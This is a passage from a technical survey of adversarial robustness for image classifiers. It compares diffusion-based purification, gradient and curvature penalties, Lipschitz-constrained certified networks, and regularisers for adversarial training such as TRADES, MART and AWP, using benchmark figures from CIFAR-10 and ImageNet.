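DiffPure no longer led on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.0% accuracy under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack. The ImageNet figure hardly changed, but Lee and Kim used only 20 attack steps there, and the larger drop *DiffAttack* reports suggests 38.7% is too high. The ℓ2 result held up. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 is less than a third as long as the largest change allowed under the ℓ∞ limit, so the noise hides more of it.

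The results for GDMP show how misleading BPDA can be. One kind of steering raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% and barely changed accuracy under BPDA, which stayed at about 75%, but accuracy under direct gradients fell from 38.4% to 6.9%. Steering the output towards the input presumably restores the attacker's changes along with the original detail.

### Averaged gradients and repeated submissions

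Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that attacks that average over draws still understate what an attacker can do. Some draws of the noise leave an image easy to push into the wrong class, while others don't, and the two groups may require different changes to the image. The average can then be a poor guide to either, much like the averaged loss for randomised ensembles. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws, and they report that it is effective within 10 to 30 iterations.

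They also object to judging each altered image by a single purification, because an attacker can resubmit an image until a randomised system gets it wrong. How much resubmission would lower DiffPure's 46.8% accuracy depends on how its failures are spread across images. Accuracy would not change if the system were always right on 46.8% of images and always wrong on the rest, but if every image had the same 46.8% chance of being classified correctly on each submission, almost none would survive ten.

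Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025) report in *DiffBreak* that diffusion purification "collapses" when tests account for randomness and resubmission, so the second case seems closer to the truth. They attribute the method's earlier reputation to inaccurate gradients and to tests of a single purification.

### Does purification remove the attack?

Purification removes perturbations that attackers did not design to survive it. Nie and colleagues applied DiffPure to adversarial images that had fooled the undefended classifier every time, and accuracy rose to 89.6%, about the same as on clean images. We would expect this result if the diffusion model projects images back towards natural ones.

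Attacks aimed at the whole system, however, suggest that projection is not the main source of robustness. Nie and colleagues tested a version that adds random noise at the start but none while denoising. Its clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 90.8%, but its accuracy under attack was 39.9%, compared with 70.6% for the version that also adds noise while denoising. If projection explained most of the robustness, the two versions should have been nearly equally robust. The fixed-seed experiment by Lucas and colleagues, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

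*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests this more directly by giving the attacker the random draws in advance. A purifier that removes perturbations should still do so when the attacker knows the draws. The paper finds that diffusion purifiers lack this ability and rely on randomness to steer the attacker away from effective perturbation directions. This attacker knows more than the usual white-box convention allows, so the experiment explains the source of the robustness but does not fairly measure its extent.

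Kassis and colleagues reject the projection account outright. They prove that a gradient attack on the full system effectively targets the diffusion model, not the classifier, and makes its outputs follow an adversarial distribution. On their account, the purifier itself generates the wrong content. Nie and colleagues had tried attacking the diffusion model alone and found it less effective, leaving 85.0% accuracy compared with 75.9% when they attacked the whole system. But their attack only tried to make the output differ from the input in any direction, and most such differences don't change the label. They also ran it before the better gradients were available.

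Failed optimisation clearly explains the roughly 24 points that DiffPure lost on CIFAR-10, and probably some of the remaining 46% too, given the results under repeated submissions. Some of the gain is probably real, though, because the ordinary classifier scores zero under the same budget, and certificates for a denoiser with a vote prove that noise and denoising can protect against small ℓ2 changes.

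### Recent defences, and the price of a prediction

One response has been to train the purifier against attacks. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* adds adversarial perturbations to the diffusion model's training and reports better robustness. Purification originally appealed partly because the designer didn't need to know the attack in advance, and this training gives up some of that advantage. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adjusts the noise to each image, so an attacker can also try to influence how the noise is chosen.

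Attackers have also changed the kind of perturbation they use. *TARO* (2026) reports that a version of DiffPure drops to 0.0% under a low-frequency attack from Kassis and colleagues, and that its own purifier resists the attack better. Low-frequency changes vary smoothly across broad areas of an image, so a purifier that redraws fine detail will tend to leave them in place. The attack isn't restricted to the usual norm limit, so the 0.0% can't be compared with the figures in the table above.

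The earlier problem with testing purifiers also appears in newer applications. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) still relies on BPDA with averaging because full gradients take too much computation. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 81% accuracy against that kind of attack but 47% against direct gradients, so a good result against it is weak evidence for any new purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies attacks on the pages that AI agents view. It includes tests of JPEG compression and added noise, two substitutes for a diffusion model that need less computation. On 60 pages, an attacker who knew about the defence cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise.

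Some papers also still use old figures. In 2026, Habibi and colleagues compared their oscillator network with DiffPure, using the original accuracy of 71.29% for a larger classifier. Lee and Kim had already reduced that accuracy to 51.1% in 2023.

Purification also makes classification much slower. Nie and colleagues found that a 2017 graphics card took 0.055 seconds to classify a CIFAR-10 image without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it, about 190 times as long. An ImageNet image took 17 seconds with DiffPure. An adversarially trained network predicts as fast as an ordinary one of the same design, because all the extra computation happens during training. Training can take a huge amount of computation, and Habibi and colleagues cite more than 10²¹ operations for the largest CIFAR-10 models, but the developer only has to do it once.

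Using fewer denoising steps would make DiffPure faster, and *ADBM* found that extra steps add little robustness. Lee and Kim's improved defence instead uses more steps. It purifies each image eight times in a row, starting with small amounts of noise, and combines ten such sequences. By their settings, this takes 4,700 runs of the denoiser per prediction. The defence kept 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about ten points less than the adversarially trained network, which needs no denoiser. Nie and colleagues reported a gain from adding purification to an adversarially trained network, but Lee and Kim found that it lowered one such network's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

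## Penalties on slope and curvature, and bounds on how fast outputs change

Regularisation adds computation during training, but not to every prediction as purification does. Some regularisers add a penalty to the training loss, which tends to make the network less sensitive to changes in its input but doesn't guarantee a limit. Others restrict the weights so that the outputs cannot change faster than a known rate, which makes a robustness certificate possible.

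### A penalty on the gradient

For a small change δ, the loss rises by about δ·∇ₓL. Maximising this over the attacker's budget gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_q , \qquad \frac1p + \frac1q = 1 .$$

The norm on the right is the dual of the attacker's norm. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign and gains ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. An ℓ2 attacker moves along the gradient and gains ε times its ℓ2 norm, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. An ℓ1 attacker can change the pixel values by a total of ε and puts all of that change into the most sensitive one, so it gains ε times the largest absolute slope, which is the ℓ∞ norm of the gradient.

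The formula extends the result for the linear classifier, whose output an ℓ∞ attacker could shift by at most ε‖w‖₁. It suggests training a model to minimise L + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ as a defence against such an attacker. To first order, this is the same as training on FGSM examples, a method that gave no protection against PGD at large budgets.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested a similar loss, L + λ‖∇ₓL‖₂². Ross's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), compares it to ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared weights) applied to the network's local linear approximations. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the training method, double backpropagation, in 1992. Each step first finds the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and adds its squared length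 to the loss. It then backpropagates through that calculation to find how the weights should change. Double backpropagation slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers and on letters in many typefaces. The penalised networks did well on adversarial examples made for other networks, and at budgets above 0.3 they generally beat adversarial training. But Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that the networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". They also chose the penalty's strength by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples, so it was tuned to the attack against which the method did best. Their adversarially trained baseline was also weak, because it was trained against only FGSM examples at a budget of 0.3.

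The penalty changed what the networks learned. Many of the altered digits that fooled them looked like the digit the attacker wanted, and people in a small pilot study rated these mistakes as more legitimate.

The loss gradient can also be small when the class scores change steeply with the input. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient equals Jᵀ(p − y), where the Jacobian J holds the slope of every class score with respect to every input number, p is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. If the network is right and very confident, p − y is almost zero, so the gradient is too, even if J is large.

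If the cat-and-dog classifier turns its score of 0.5 into a probability with the logistic function, the ℓ1 norm of its loss gradient is about 11.6. Multiplying every weight by 100 raises the score to 50 and cuts the norm to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. The penalty on this image is then almost zero, but every decision is the same and an attack at 8/255 still works. Defensive distillation looked strong because it also shrank the gradient by making the scores larger.

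Jakubovitz and Giryes proposed a Jacobian penalty in 2018. The usual form sums the squared derivatives of the class scores with respect to the input. Multiplying the scores by 100 would multiply this penalty by 10,000, so a network can't evade it by scaling up its scores. Computing the exact Jacobian takes one backward pass per class, though designers can use a random estimate instead. Like the gradient penalty, the Jacobian penalty measures the slope only at the training images.

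### When the dual norm is the wrong choice

For a linear model with squared error, no approximation is necessary. If the error on an example is r = y − w·x, an ℓ∞ attacker can increase its size to |r| + ε‖w‖₁, so the worst loss is

$$\big(|r| + \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon |r|\,\|w\|_1 + \varepsilon^2\|w\|_1^2 .$$

For certain problems, adversarial training is exactly equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty that depends on the data and weighs more heavily on badly fitted examples. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) attributes this result to Ribeiro and colleagues.

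A penalty also builds in an assumption about the pattern to be learned, so the dual norm is still not always the best choice for accuracy on new data. An ℓ1 penalty, for example, pushes many weights to exactly zero, which helps if only a few pixel values matter and hurts if the true pattern is spread over thousands. The assumption can determine which penalty works best when there are few training examples, but it makes little difference when there are plenty.

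*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) analyses adversarially trained binary classifiers under various attacks and penalties as the number of dimensions grows very large. When data are scarce, the type of penalty matters more as the perturbations get larger. Penalising the dual norm often works well, but another norm can work better with little data. This is a reason to be cautious about using the dual norm by default, but the theory covers an idealised setting and doesn't establish which penalty to use for deep networks.

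### Flat at the image, curved around it

A more basic problem is that the gradient describes the loss at a single point. A better approximation adds the curvature:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta ,$$

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. If the gradient is zero and the curvature in some direction is ν, the gradient penalty is zero, but a step of length ε in that direction raises the loss by ½νε².

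A gradient penalty can favour the less robust of two networks. For example, two binary classifiers might both have a loss of 0.1 on an image and misclassify it once the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The penalty would favour the first network, whose loss has zero gradient at the image, but that loss has a curvature of 5, so the attack raises it by ½ × 5 × 0.5² = 0.625, to 0.725, and succeeds. The second network's loss rises linearly with slope 1, so the attack raises it by 0.5, to 0.6, and fails.

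Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved bounds on the smallest change that fools a network under this approximation. If the loss has to rise by c, and ν is the largest curvature in any direction, the change must have a length of at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right).$$

With c = 0.59 and a slope of 1, this distance is 0.59 if there is no curvature and 0.33 if the curvature is 5. The upper bound has the same form and equals the lower one if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. These two directions were roughly aligned in their CIFAR-10 networks, with an average cosine of 0.43 before fine-tuning on adversarial examples and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

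They also found that adversarial fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature. This is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since a linear loss can be steep or gentle. Reducing the curvature removes the rise in loss that the slope doesn't predict, and the slope then determines how much damage an attacker can do.

Their regulariser, CURE, measures how much the gradient changes over a short step h:

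$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2 ,$$

where z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the gradient. This approximates the curvature in a direction where it tends to be large, without computing the 3,072 × 3,072 Hessian. The regulariser needs two backward passes per step, while a strong attack inside adversarial training needs about ten. CURE also starts from an ordinary trained network and takes only 20 more passes through the data.

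On CIFAR-10, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, CURE raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.0% to 36.3% and a WideResNet's from 0.0% to 41.4%. Adversarial training gave 43.7% and 45.8%. The abstract's description of CURE as "on par with adversarial training" is generous, given the seven-point gap on the ResNet-18. The experiment is more persuasive as an explanation of adversarial training, because CURE recovers most of the robustness just by reducing curvature, without ever training on the loss at an attacked image.

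### Penalising the error of the straight-line approximation

Local linearity regularisation, from Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, checks the whole budget instead of one short step. It searches for the permitted change at which the straight-line prediction is most wrong:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

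The triangle inequality guarantees that a permitted change δ alters the loss by at most |δᵀ∇ₓL| + γ, whatever the shape of the loss. This limit is 0.625 for the example network with the curved loss and 0.5 for the one with the straight loss, so it ranks them correctly.

Training adds λγ + μ|δᵀ∇ₓL| to the loss, using the δ that the search finds. The search is a form of PGD, but it needs far fewer steps than adversarial training. When Qin and colleagues used only one or two PGD steps for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, γ was roughly a hundred times larger than with four or more. The networks had learned a jagged loss on which the short attack failed, and their accuracy under a strong attack was 0.0%, compared with 44.5% for a network trained with two steps and only the γ penalty.

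The table compares methods that Qin and colleagues retrained on the same WideResNet, with CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. The stronger attack targets every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt works.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | Every wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
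| Local linearity | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

A network published by CURE's designers did worse, scoring 37.6% under the stronger attack. On a deeper WideResNet, the local linearity method reached 52.8% and TRADES reached 50.5%. But the network published by TRADES's designers scored 52.6% in the same test, so the local linearity method was level with the best on CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the local linearity penalty kept 47.0% accuracy under attack and adversarial training kept 39.7%. Their clean accuracies were 72.7% and 69.2%. Training with the penalty took 7 hours, compared with 36 for adversarial training on the same 128 processors, because its search used 2 steps and adversarial training's PGD attack used 30. Qin and colleagues tested only 1,000 images and did not run an attack targeting every wrong class, which would have taken days with 1,000 classes.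 On CIFAR-10, that attack lowered the accuracy of adversarial training more than that of the penalty, so omitting it on ImageNet probably did not create the penalty's lead. At 16/255, both methods kept only about 6% accuracy, and the penalty's clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

### When a flatter loss is real robustness

A small gradient at an image may mean that the classifier is robust there, so the correct class scores highest for every perturbation within the budget. It may also mean that the loss has saturated, as in the classifier with weights 100 times larger, or that the image lies at the bottom of a narrow dip in the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness.

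An attack can get around saturation by targeting the difference between class scores instead of the loss. Starting from random points and taking many steps helps it climb out of a dip in the loss. If the loss is close to linear over the whole perturbation budget, these stronger attacks should find little more than a simple one does. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. After adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD, so the simpler attack was almost as effective as the stronger one.

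CURE passes this kind of test reasonably well. Its WideResNet kept 41.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, almost the same as under 20, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving 44.5%. In the table, targeting every wrong class lowered accuracy by about 2 points each for CURE and local linearity and about 5 for adversarial training, which Qin and colleagues take as a possible sign of some gradient masking in adversarial training. Agreement between attacks is evidence against masking but not proof, since Popovic and colleagues showed that a noise defence can pass the usual checks and still be masking its gradients.

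The formula above gives a certified radius only if ν is a limit on the curvature everywhere near the image, not just a measurement at one point. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such limits layer by layer and also uses them as a training penalty. Most work on certified networks limits the slope instead.

### The Lipschitz constant and the certified radius

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for image x. The network is Lipschitz with constant K if

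$$\|F(x) - F(x')\|_2 \le K\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad\text{for all } x, x' .$$

No change to the input can then move the scores more than K times as far.

To change the label, an attacker has to make some rival's score catch up with the winner's. If the gap, or margin, is m, the shortest way is to lower the winner by m/2 and raise the rival by m/2. This moves the list of scores a distance of √((m/2)² + (m/2)²) = m/√2. The image must move at least 1/K times as far, so the label cannot change within

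$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,K} .$$

A margin of 0.7 with K = 1 certifies a radius of about 0.49. The margin comes from one ordinary prediction, so this certificate needs no sampling and can fail only through errors in the computation. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, gives the theorem for other norms. If changes to the image and to the scores are both measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is 2K, because the attacker can move both scores by the full amount.

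A margin can't show how robust a network is unless the Lipschitz constant K is also known. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. A network with K = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 on the same image, which by the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

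They also point out that randomised smoothing relies on a bound on how fast outputs change. Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed vote share changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, and applying the margin argument to it gives the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues. Smoothing obtains its bound by averaging over noise, whereas Lipschitz networks are constructed to satisfy one.

### Building layers that cannot stretch

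A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a Lipschitz constant equal to W's spectral norm. This norm is W's largest singular value, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

The product can be far higher than the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave both numbers unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the true constant is still 1 but the product is over a million, and dividing by it would make any certificate useless.

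Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix W by an estimate of its spectral norm. Power iteration produces the estimate by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by W and its transpose until the vector aligns with the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early leaves it too small. If it is 2% too small in each of 30 layers, the product of the true norms after division is about 1.83 instead of 1, and the certified radius is almost twice what the proof supports. Other algorithms avoid this problem by approaching the norm from above.

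Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues proposed in 2017, push every singular value towards 1, not just the largest. A matrix with all its singular values equal to 1 is orthogonal. It preserves all distances, so a stack of such layers cannot have the mismatch in the example. The penalty for each layer is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big\|W^\top W - I\big\|_F^2 ,$$

where I is the identity matrix and the norm adds up squared entries. With a suitable step size, one gradient step on the penalty changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Starting from 0.5, four steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In practice the classification loss pulls the weights elsewhere, and repeating the correction until it converges would be too slow. The layers end up only nearly orthogonal, which may reduce sensitivity but does not fix K at 1.

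Later designs make the matrix orthogonal by construction. One way is to learn an unrestricted matrix θ and use the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ as the weights. These weights are orthogonal for any θ, so the layer never stretches its input. In two dimensions, they are a rotation by a learned angle. Making a convolution orthogonal is harder because it often requires extra computation in every layer.

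*LipNeXt* removes the convolutions. Each block multiplies the channels at every position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right, and multiplies again. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps around the image's edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Training applies small rotations directly to the orthogonal matrices and removes the accumulated error once per pass through the data. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

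The rest of the network must also stay within the limit. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards information that later layers cannot restore. Many designs therefore sort pairs of values instead, and LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. The attention layers in transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply functions of the input together. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

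### Training for large margins, and the best results so far

A network with K = 1 and tiny margins has valid but useless certificates. Certifying a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, the smallest that researchers usually report, requires a margin of at least 0.2. With ten classes and the other nine tied, a margin of 0.2 gives the top class a softmax probability of only 12%. An ordinary network could scale up its scores to become more confident, but this one can't do so without exceeding K = 1.

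Special loss functions deal with this. One common version subtracts √2Kε from the right class's score during training, so that class has to win by at least that much. It also divides the scores by a temperature. At a temperature of 0.05, a margin of 0.2 becomes 4 and the winner's probability is 86%, so widening the margin further soon reduces the loss very little. With a higher temperature, training continues to widen the margin, which improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. The 2025 design BRONet adds a loss that stops rewarding wider margins on images whose margins are already large.

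*LipNeXt*, from January 2026, reports the best certified results found for this family. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. "Extra images" are training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Extra images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
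| *LipNeXt*, 256 million weights | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| *LipNeXt*, 512 million weights | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

With enough weights and extra images, the loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now only a few points compared with ordinary networks, which reach about 95%. Without the extra images, the loss is about ten points. Increasing network size has mainly helped clean accuracy. Doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million weights, with extra images for both, added 4.5 points of clean accuracy but less than one point of certified accuracy at each of the two larger radii. More data also has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% of certified accuracy.

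Lipschitz networks lose much more clean accuracy on ImageNet. A LipNeXt model with two billion weights has 57.0% clean accuracy and certifies 41.2% of images at radius 36/255. The paper claims a gain of 3 points over earlier work, but the comparison is with a BRONet trained without extra images. With extra images, BRONet certified 40.7% using 86 million weights. A second model with two billion weights, trained for radius 1, has 41.0% clean accuracy and certifies 22.4% of images at that radius, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Randomised smoothing had already reached 37% at radius 1 in 2019 and has since passed 50%. Lipschitz networks therefore suit small radii. They also suit fast systems, because they need one pass per image and smoothing needs thousands.

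These radii are small in ℓ∞ terms. A radius of 36/255 covers changing every number in a CIFAR-10 image by only about two-thirds of a brightness step, whereas the usual budget is 8 steps.

A certificate's validity also depends on the code that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues used formal verification to examine a certifier for an earlier Lipschitz method and found flaws that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although a large share had adversarial examples within that distance. LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so its guarantee depends on whether the trained matrices are orthogonal. Evaluators can check this by computing the matrices' singular values in higher precision.

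### What weight decay and dropout add

Weight decay, which is standard in ordinary training, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. For a linear classifier whose loss requires a fixed margin, this favours the boundary farthest from the training images in ℓ2 distance, which helps. But smaller weights do not help by themselves. Halving every weight in the cat-and-dog classifier halves both the score, to 0.25, and the worst shift at 8/255, to 0.48, so the shift still exceeds the score and the attack still works.

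Weight decay is also poorly suited to controlling a deep network's Lipschitz bound, because it penalises the sum of each weight matrix's squared singular values, while the bound depends on the largest one. A matrix with a hundred singular values of 1 has the same penalty as a matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 10, but only the second can stretch a change in its input tenfold. If a layer is followed by batch normalisation, shrinking its weights hardly changes the network's behaviour, because the normalisation rescales the layer's outputs to a standard size.

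Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training and scales up the rest. If it drops each input of a linear model with probability q, the average squared error increases by

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2 .$$

Like the penalty from training noise, dropout limits the typical effect of independent changes, not the worst-case effect. Designers normally switch dropout off for prediction. Leaving it on would produce another randomised defence, similar to stochastic activation pruning.

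There is little direct evidence on either technique as a defence. Ross and Doshi-Velez used dropout in every network they tested, including the undefended baselines, which were vulnerable to attack. Rice and colleagues found that, in adversarial training, classical regularisation could not prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls while training continues. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that smoother activation functions can largely prevent it.

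## Regularisers added to adversarial training

Plain adversarial training minimises only the loss on the attacked image x′ = x + δ. Researchers have tried to improve on it by keeping the inner attack and adding a second objective, such as producing similar outputs for x and x′ or staying accurate when a second attack changes the network's weights.

### TRADES

A classifier can fail on an image under attack because it was wrong already, or because it was right but the image lies close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push it across. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) call the share of images that fail for the first reason the natural error and the share that fail for the second the boundary error. The robust error is their sum.

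Reducing natural error can increase robust error. Suppose the inputs lie on a line divided into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because the attacker cannot change its answer.

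Their method, TRADES, gives each error its own term in the training loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence that the attacker can create between the network's probabilities for the clean image and for the altered one. PGD searches for that maximum, but it cannot start at the clean image, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero, so TRADES first moves the image by a tiny random amount.

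The second term does not use the label, so designers can also apply it to unlabelled images. If the network calls a cat "dog" with the same confidence before and after the attack, the second term is zero, and only the first term pushes the network towards the right answer.

The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it to 5 increased robust accuracy to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy to 81.7%. The second increase in β added about a third as much robust accuracy as the first and lowered clean accuracy by about one point more.

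A larger WideResNet trained with β = 6 kept 56.6% accuracy under this attack, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the labels the models predicted.

The same experiments show how much robustness depends on the inner attack. A method from 2016 also trains the model to give consistent answers, but between an image and a copy with random Gaussian noise. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.15%, compared with 49.1% for TRADES even with β = 1.

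### MART and adversarial weight perturbation

An altered image is an adversarial example only if the model was right about the original. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, built their method, MART, on this point. Its loss is

$$\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x'), y\big) + \beta\,\big(1 - p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

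where p_y(x) is the probability that the network gives the right class on the clean image. BCE is cross-entropy on the attacked image plus an extra penalty on the strongest wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y(x) is 0.05 for an image that the network gets right with 95% confidence and 0.8 for one where the right class gets only 20%. The consistency term therefore counts sixteen times as much for the second image.

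Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced, adds a second inner maximisation, this time over the weights:

$$\min_\theta \max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta+v,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The change v to each layer is at most a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights, typically 0.5%. At each training step, the method attacks the images, shifts the weights slightly to raise the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, in the hope that they work better on new images.

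Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) retrained three of these methods in *Robust Alignment*. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training | ResNet-18, clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.9% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 87.5% | 51.0% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 52.1% | 47.6% | 85.4% | 51.9% |
| MART | 77.9% | 53.6% | 46.7% | 82.8% | 50.9% |

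TRADES gained 0.9 points under AutoAttack on both networks and lost two to three points of clean accuracy. MART gained 1.8 points under PGD on the ResNet-18, but this gain disappeared under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy fell by five points. MART did better on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where its WideResNet beat plain adversarial training by about one point under AutoAttack.

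TRADES's lead has therefore shrunk from the nearly ten points that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2019 to about one. The stronger attack explains only part of the drop. Qin and colleagues also found a gap of less than one point when they used the same network for both methods, so the 2019 comparison with an older published network probably reflected other differences in training.

Giving some images more weight than others can also reduce accuracy under attack. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (2023) describes GAIRAT as reweighting each image by its geometry; the method puts more weight on images near the decision boundary. Wang, Ye and colleagues quote an accuracy of 37.7% for GAIRAT under AutoAttack, on a network closely related to ResNet-18, which is nine points below their own result for plain adversarial training.

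The quoted figure for AWP on that same network is 50.1%, about three points above plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 it is 25.2%, almost the same as the 25.0% for plain adversarial training. These comparisons mix results from different papers, so small gaps mean little. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found that AWP's gain comes mainly from suppressing robust overfitting, and that larger weight changes reduced robustness. If so, any good remedy for overfitting should give much of the same gain.

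### Logit pairing, the regulariser that failed

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed a penalty on the distance between a network's logits for the clean and the attacked image. With z for the logits, its training loss has the form

$$\alpha L(x', y) + (1-\alpha) L(x, y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2 .$$

The paper claimed that its ImageNet networks had the best accuracy so far under both white-box and black-box attacks. Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) described an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to 0.6%. The attack stayed within the original paper's threat model, in which the attacker must make the network predict a particular wrong class.

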